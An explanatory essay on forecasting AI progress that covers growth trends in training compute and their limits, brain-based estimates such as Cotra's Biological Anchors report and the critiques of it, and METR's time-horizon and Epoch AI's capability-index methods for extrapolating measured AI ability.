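Training compute fell behind the trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, when the trend called for more than 500 times as much. Extended to October 2026, the trend reaches 5.5 × 10³² FLOP, about a million times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which the research institute Epoch AI listed in 2026 as the largest known training run. Companies now publish little about their training, so there may well have been a larger run. But even if that run used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the extrapolation would still be 100,000 times too high.

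Training compute could not keep growing 11.5-fold a year because the hardware would have cost too much. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs of the time cost a few million dollars. Suppose it cost $5 million, and that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use. Spending would then have to grow 7.7-fold a year. The hardware for one training run would have cost $1 trillion by late 2023, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's yearly hardware budget. By late 2026 it would have cost over $400 trillion, roughly four times the world's annual economic output.

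Within weeks, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this pace would quickly become unaffordable. He was right, and anyone could have checked his argument at the time with simple arithmetic.

Early growth was fast partly because it started from a small base. AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and most researchers before 2014 used no more than eight. A laboratory can go from 2 chips to 200 without much trouble, but the same hundredfold increase from 200,000 chips would require 20 million, with about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

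### Growth since then

Training compute has kept growing exponentially, but at a lower rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Fivefold annual growth means doubling about every five months, far faster than Moore's law. Over ten years, growth at the low end of the interval would multiply compute by about one million, and growth at the high end by about 60 million.

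Much of this growth came from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on the largest training runs rose 2.4-fold a year, and the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Developers also ran training for longer, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because better chips and methods arrive while a run is still going, and Epoch AI thinks this source of growth may run out around 2027.

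### Limits on further growth

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's expected capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which build AI data centres, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a projection from June 2026 that five of these companies would soon invest more than their operations bring in. They can borrow the difference for a while, but they can't keep spending an ever-growing multiple of their income.

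Money is probably not the immediate limit for the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues this from the case of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

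Frontier labs have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 percent, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40 percent after 2.4 years and 80 percent after less than five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

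The supply of compute is already tight. Axios reported that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year.

Electricity is another constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that, if growth continued, the leading system of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. The New Carlisle data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Power needs grow more slowly than compute. Over ten years, chips became 12 times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic cut power needs by another factor of 8, and longer training runs spread the work over 4 times as many days.

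Text may run short too. At 20 tokens per parameter, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the text needed grows 2.2-fold. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good text exist. Starting from 41 trillion tokens for a run the size of Grok 4's, a developer would need all 300 trillion by around the end of 2027. This is the least certain of the limits. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and Genewein and colleagues think that models may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate themselves.

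### What "the compute trend" refers to now

Until about 2023, most training compute went into predicting text, which developers call pre-training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI increased pre-training about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI then increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which disappointed many people. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. tmychow finds that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as the earlier trend implied, so pre-training still worked, but developers had found cheaper ways to get similar gains.

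The most important factor was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers used it to produce reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Writing these steps moves some of the computing from training to inference, when the model is used.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a chart of final training runs would show a decline. But OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and most of that money paid for experiments and other work outside the final training run.

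Further gains from reinforcement learning may require far more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's published results that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Such increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it accounts for one ten-thousandth of training compute, a 10,000-fold increase only doubles the total, but the next one multiplies the total by about 5,000. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which requires more compute for every answer.

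Since companies now divide their compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers, several different quantities could count as the compute trend. Epoch AI has estimates for at least these:

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
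| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–25 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips in the world, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

Compounded over ten years, the first and last of these rates produce totals that differ by a factor of about a thousand. A forecast that "compute will keep growing at its present rate" therefore means very little unless the forecaster specifies which row's rate they mean.

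In the long run, growth in chip sales limits the other trends. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that sales growth had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's chips. It found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a temporary lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's total stock of computing power will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the stock's growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold, which is already close.

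The same analysis, from November 2026, found that capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Newer chips are much better in both, but operations per second doesn't measure either. A forecaster who looked only at operations per second would have missed almost half of the growth in agent capacity.

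AI kept becoming more capable even as growth in inputs slowed. The best score on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Algorithmic progress also contributed, and the table omits most of it.

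## Can growth in computing power date human-level AI?

An accurate forecast of training compute can date human-level AI only if ability rises with compute and the forecaster knows how much compute human-level AI requires. Most forecasters have estimated that requirement from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence.

### Matching the speed of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early attempt to date human-level AI from growth in computing power in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated how much computing the retina does and used that to put the whole brain at about 10¹³ operations a second. He then extended the trend in computer speed, projected that supercomputers would reach that level by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time.

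The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on schedule. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky dates its arrival to 2008 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). If anything, that is too late, since Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ operations a second in 2002. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ in 2008, so a fast enough machine existed before 2010 even if Moravec had underestimated the brain a hundredfold. Human-level AI had still not been built by then. Moravec had moved his date for it to 2040 by 1999, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

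Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on the price of computing. In 2001 he estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 2023 as Kurzweil's date for strong AI, but AI Futures Project places his forecast for AI itself in the late 2020s. A $1,199 graphics card of 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4080, did about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second at ordinary precision, hundreds of times less than Kurzweil had forecast for $1,000. The shortfall is smaller with the less precise arithmetic that AI can use.

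Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer could run a program as demanding as the brain. But somebody has to produce that program first, and if it is a neural network, training it takes far more computing than running it. Alexander estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of machine that runs it would have taken decades or centuries.

### The Biological Anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this by estimating the compute needed for training. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is about transformative AI, which she defined as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander thinks an AI would probably have to be about as smart as people to have that effect.

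Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, which was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on roughly one signal a second, and each signal counts as about one operation. Cotra assumed that an AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain, so it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Judging by the neural networks of the time, such an AI would have about 10¹⁵ parameters. Scaling laws then gave the compute needed to train it:

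training compute ≈ 10³⁰ × H FLOP

Here H is the "effective horizon", roughly the number of seconds a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to its parameters helped. (This is not the same as an AI's time horizon.) A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might get none for years.

Cotra did not know the right value of H, so she tried three ranges. She added three more estimates, or anchors, based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's summary of the report and the weights from Alexander's review.

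| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing done by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
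| Evolution | Computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by about 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. The last figure is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes vastly outnumber animals with larger brains. The lifetime anchor assumes a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. The total is 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-3's training took. Cotra thought this was far too low and raised it to 10²⁸, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

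According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), the combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to requirements from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, a range of 26 orders of magnitude.

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra forecast when somebody could afford it:

- **Price.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. The price would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a million-fold.
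- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a ceiling that differed between anchors.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

Suppose training human-level AI in 2020 would have required 10³³ FLOP, at a cost of ten quadrillion dollars. By 2040 the price of computing has halved eight times, so a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Spending has reached $181 billion, enough for 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the requirement has fallen to 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the training run is just affordable.

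Cotra's median date was later than 2040 because she thought the requirement was probably above 10³³. Her model put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. When she published the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Alexander tested how much the date depended on the inputs. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed both economic growth and the fall in prices, and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because these changes offset each other. This made the model look robust, though even his faster rate of algorithmic progress was still much too slow.

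### Does the brain's computing power matter?

Yudkowsky thought the approach would fail whatever its inputs. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute an AI requires at each level of knowledge. Only computing power follows a steady trend that anyone can extend. He wrote that "we know almost nothing" about how compute requirements depend on knowledge.

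His main reason is that brains and computers work differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in sequence when it recognises a face, and it makes up for this by using a huge number of neurons at once. A computer chip performs billions of steps in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general. Some tasks that take the brain many operations should therefore take a computer far fewer.

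Yudkowsky also compared computation with electric power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the comparison is meaningless. He thinks that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it.

Alexander made a similar objection with a parody. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, so he assumes a ship will too once it is as large as the moon. He believes the moon is 350 kilometres across, a tenth of its actual width. Ships passed 100 metres in length around 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, a doubling time of 15 years, which he rounds up to 18. Growing from 200 metres to 350,000 metres takes 10.8 doublings,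 or 194 years, so he arrives at a date of 2052.

Alexander chose the numbers to match Cotra's median. With the moon's real diameter of 3,475 kilometres, the date would be 2111, which is no more sensible. Larger ships do not get any closer to space, so the scientist needed to know about rockets to make the forecast.

Cotra's defenders answer that compute, unlike the length of ships, contributes to the result. A developer with unlimited compute and no understanding could in principle rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. Understanding lets people reach the same result with less compute, which Cotra's model counts as algorithmic progress. Alexander's fictional Victorian replies that one could always stand a very long ship on its end and climb into space. This is a fair objection, because the ability to substitute compute for understanding in principle can still be useless for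 predicting a date.

Experience with actual AI systems is a better defence. Karnofsky (2021), then head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast based on electric power seriously if AI had steadily improved as its power use rose and no better measure existed. Compute had that kind of record, since networks with more of it performed better and had begun to succeed at vision and speech when their computing power was within a few factors of ten of the brain's.

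Yudkowsky used his own historical test to challenge the estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. That rate implies that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should therefore have matched the AI of 2021 if given 50 times as much compute as it used, which he considered plainly untrue. The researcher Mark Xu replied that each method benefits from extra compute only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point.

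Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, used figures from chess to compare the contributions of hardware and software. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But almost no amount of hardware would bring the 1995 software up to the level of 2015. The measured contribution of algorithms therefore depends heavily on the level of performance used for the comparison.

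In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky also argued that the method was most useful for setting limits. Training one giant model with the methods of 2020 is a crude way to build an AI, so the date when someone could afford it is a rough upper limit, and better ideas would make the date earlier. On this reading, AI that arrives early does not refute Cotra's report. But Cotra had also given reasons why the method might be too optimistic, and she settled on the result as a central estimate.

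*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra gave a probability distribution for the compute requirement but only single figures for prices, algorithms and spending, which made her range of dates too narrow. It also calls her forecast of computing prices too optimistic, since they had recently been halving every three to four years, and concludes that the date should be later and less certain. One reader replied that more uncertainty also raises the chance of an early date, and that chips designed for AI would improve faster than chips in general.

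### How the inputs turned out

In February 2026 Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's forecast with more recent estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, that John Croxton had collected the year before. Alexander found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she had put algorithmic progress at about 30 percent a year, while the later estimate was about 200 percent, a tripling each year.

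Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve factors of ten in effective compute. The number of years needed to cross it is

12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The later estimate is that compute grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms also improve by 30 percent a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and the wait is 18 years. If algorithms improve by 200 percent a year, effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year and the wait is 12 years.

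Those six years are only part of the error. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 were a doubling of spending every two years and a halving of prices every 2.5 years, which together give compute growth of only 1.9-fold. (Alexander writes that she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but this seems to be a slip, since her assumptions multiply to about 2.4.)

| | Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve factors of ten |
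|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold | 31 |
| Later estimate for algorithms only | 1.9-fold | 3-fold | 5.6-fold | 16 |
| Later estimate for compute only | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Later estimates for both | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.8-fold | 12 |

Counting 31 years from 2020 gives 2051, almost exactly Cotra's median. Correcting either input alone removes 13 to 15 of those years, so her low estimate of compute growth matters nearly as much as the error Alexander blames. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because she expected spending to rise much faster before 2025. Her figure of $1 billion for the largest run that year was reasonable, since the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions. Rising costs will probably slow the growth of compute, so her lower rate may still be right for later years.

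### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong

Cotra relied mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet had in 2012, and recorded the compute used. The newest needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year.

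Cotra then lowered this rate because she expected slower gains on a task harder than image recognition, which has clear benchmarks that many researchers can work on directly. Nobody could measure progress toward an AI that did not exist yet. Her argument was sensible, but like Tybout's reasons for departing from the historical relation between energy and output, it made the forecast worse. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the unadjusted 68 percent would have given a wait of 15 years instead of 18.

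Even the unadjusted figure was too low. Alexander cites later research showing that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. By 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had found most of the simple ways to do it with less computing power. The hardest tasks left more room for improvement, much as Christiano had found in chess. This may not be the whole explanation, because Genewein and colleagues report a threefold yearly gain for AlexNet itself.

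Estimates for language models mostly agree with the higher rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. At threefold a year, methods improve a hundredfold in a little over four years. Cotra had capped all future algorithmic gains at about a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so raising the yearly rate in her model would not have been enough without raising the cap too.

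Cotra had acknowledged this weakness. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also pointed out how little evidence supported it, but only in passing, while arguing that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law. Alexander credits him with seeing that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two poorly known numbers.

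A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted other inputs if this one had made the date look too early. Alexander doubted this because, he said, she had used the only study of its kind. Cotra also mentioned a 2013 review of six fields, but its rates were similar or slightly slower, so using it would not have corrected the error. By 2022, before the later estimates existed, she had moved her median to about 2040. The commenter noted that she attributed the change largely to further thought and discussion, not to events.

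### Feedback from AI research

Supporters of Cotra's report expected others to replace its inputs. One reader of the draft compared its framework to a climate model, which people can improve piece by piece, and thought everyone should use some version of it to estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published the most important revision in 2023. According to Alexander's summary of the model, Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. An AI that does half the work of building its successor speeds up research a great deal, while one that does 1 percent hardly affects it. Davidson's model therefore tracks how much time and extra compute AI needs to go from being able to automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks to being able to automate all of them. Alexander reports that this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

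With Croxton's revised inputs, the model's date for full automation moved from 2040 to about 2030. Alexander presents this as the result of using the right growth rates, but faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. Much of the shift came from a new guess about the compute needed for full automation. Croxton assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research, which lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He admitted that such a figure is hard to base on evidence.

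### The unknown threshold

Alexander thinks the anchors held up fairly well. He rules out the shortest horizon because existing systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and he notes that few human projects require years without a break. That leaves horizons of hours or days, near the middle of Cotra's range, and using only those barely changes her date. But he is comparing how long tasks take with how long feedback takes during training, and a model trained on quick feedback might still learn to do long tasks.

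*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that averaging helps only if the estimates have some connection to the truth. Including the number of nematodes adds nothing if that number has no bearing on how engineers build an AI. An anchor that is too high may cancel out one that is too low, but that is not evidence that the middle is right. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review of an early draft, had also criticised Cotra for combining so many approaches.

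The same 2026 critique declares Yudkowsky the winner because he expected AI well before 2050. His lean toward earlier dates now looks right, but he deliberately gave no probability distribution, so nobody can score his forecast as they can Cotra's. He also expected new methods to make compute forecasts irrelevant. The critique counts reasoning models as such a change, while Alexander thinks progress has remained smooth enough to measure in effective compute.

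Alexander judged Cotra's forecast about 20 years too late by comparing it with newer forecasts, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Her growth rates have been checked against real data, but among her estimates of the threshold, only the lifetime anchor has had anything like a test. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. If algorithms had tripled in efficiency every year since GPT-3, matching it with 2020 methods would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well above the anchor's median of 10²⁸. No second Industrial Revolution had followed, although the economic effects of a new technology can take years to appear.

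Among the untested anchors, the short-horizon median is 10³² FLOP and the long-horizon median is 10³⁷ FLOP. The largest training run would take 13 years to grow from the first to the second if effective compute grew 2.4-fold a year, but about 5 years if it grew 10.8-fold. At the faster rate, the largest run would pass the short-horizon median in 2028.

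## How far can measured AI capability be extended into the future?

Many forecasters now measure what AI can do and extend the trend, to avoid guessing how much compute human-level AI needs. They still have to choose a threshold, but it can be one people understand, such as finishing a project that takes a skilled person a month.

A single benchmark is a poor basis for extrapolating AI capability because scores stop at 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months. Researchers then switch to a harder test on which the older models would score zero, so the two sets of scores don't form a single trend. Progress on one test is also a poor guide to progress on another. The blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* imagines a forecaster in 2013 who might have extended the trend in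 speech recognition by two years but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. By 2018, language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, put easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These are some of them:

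| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

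METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths METR estimated.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

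In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1. h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's time horizon at 50 percent success. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80 percent, the expression inside σ equals ln 4, so the horizon is h / 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons about five times shorter than 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent has a 24-minute horizon at 80 percent and would finish about one in ten tasks that take a person 26 hours. At 99 percent the formula gives 35 seconds, but nobody has measured that horizon,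 and METR would need many more very short tasks to do so.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How fast it has grown

The time horizon of AI models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, as Stine's curve did.

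Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, any milestone would arrive only 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, later than predicted. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The most recent models were already above that line. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks, and estimated growth since 2023 was much faster than the long-run rate. The last column below shows how long a 12-hour horizon would take to reach a month of work at each rate.

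| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 hours to a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–25, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 26 months |
| Since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
| Since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months |

Some of the faster measured growth came from changing the set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

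The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so models crossed this easier range after 2023, just when growth seemed to speed up.

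That can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. Both horizons are above the easy stretch, and the increase amounts to a doubling about every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian object that a doubling does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, but they do not dispute the exponential growth.

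### When the models outran the tasks

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and the error bars became enormous. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures with their intervals:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
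| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 had almost twice the time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at a 50 percent success rate but a shorter one at 80 percent, so even the ranking of the two models depends on which success rate is used.

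The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. When a model's horizon is near the upper end of the range of task lengths, a few lucky or unlucky results change the estimate a lot. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

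Uncertainty about the current horizon has a fairly small effect on predicted dates. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the elevenfold range of Opus 4.6's interval changes the predicted date of a one-month horizon by 15 months, from August 2026 if we start at the top of the interval to November 2027 if we start at the bottom.

METR released a new version of the measurement, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

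This result can be compared with the trends METR had published in January, though only roughly, because the tasks had changed again. Extending Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to October 2026 gives 16 hours with a doubling time of 207 days (the original seven-month trend), 31 hours with 131 days, and 72 hours with 89 days. A working week is about 40 hours, so the original trend was too slow and the result fell between the two faster ones.

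Models did much worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, so ability may keep growing fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

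### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index does without human timings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope for each benchmark. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores at once, which in the paper were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the trend can continue after any single benchmark reaches its ceiling.

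The price of this flexibility is that the units have no meaning of their own. To give them one, the paper compares them with METR's results and finds that

time horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit is good, with capability accounting for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). By this conversion, the trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the time horizon growing 7.6-fold a year, or doubling about every four months. This is close to METR's own rate since 2023 but does not independently confirm it, because the conversion uses METR's horizons.

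A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Claude models scored higher than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

The public version of the index uses a different scale. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on this scale correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Forecasters can use such conversions to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the index and concluded that the most powerful models available could finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

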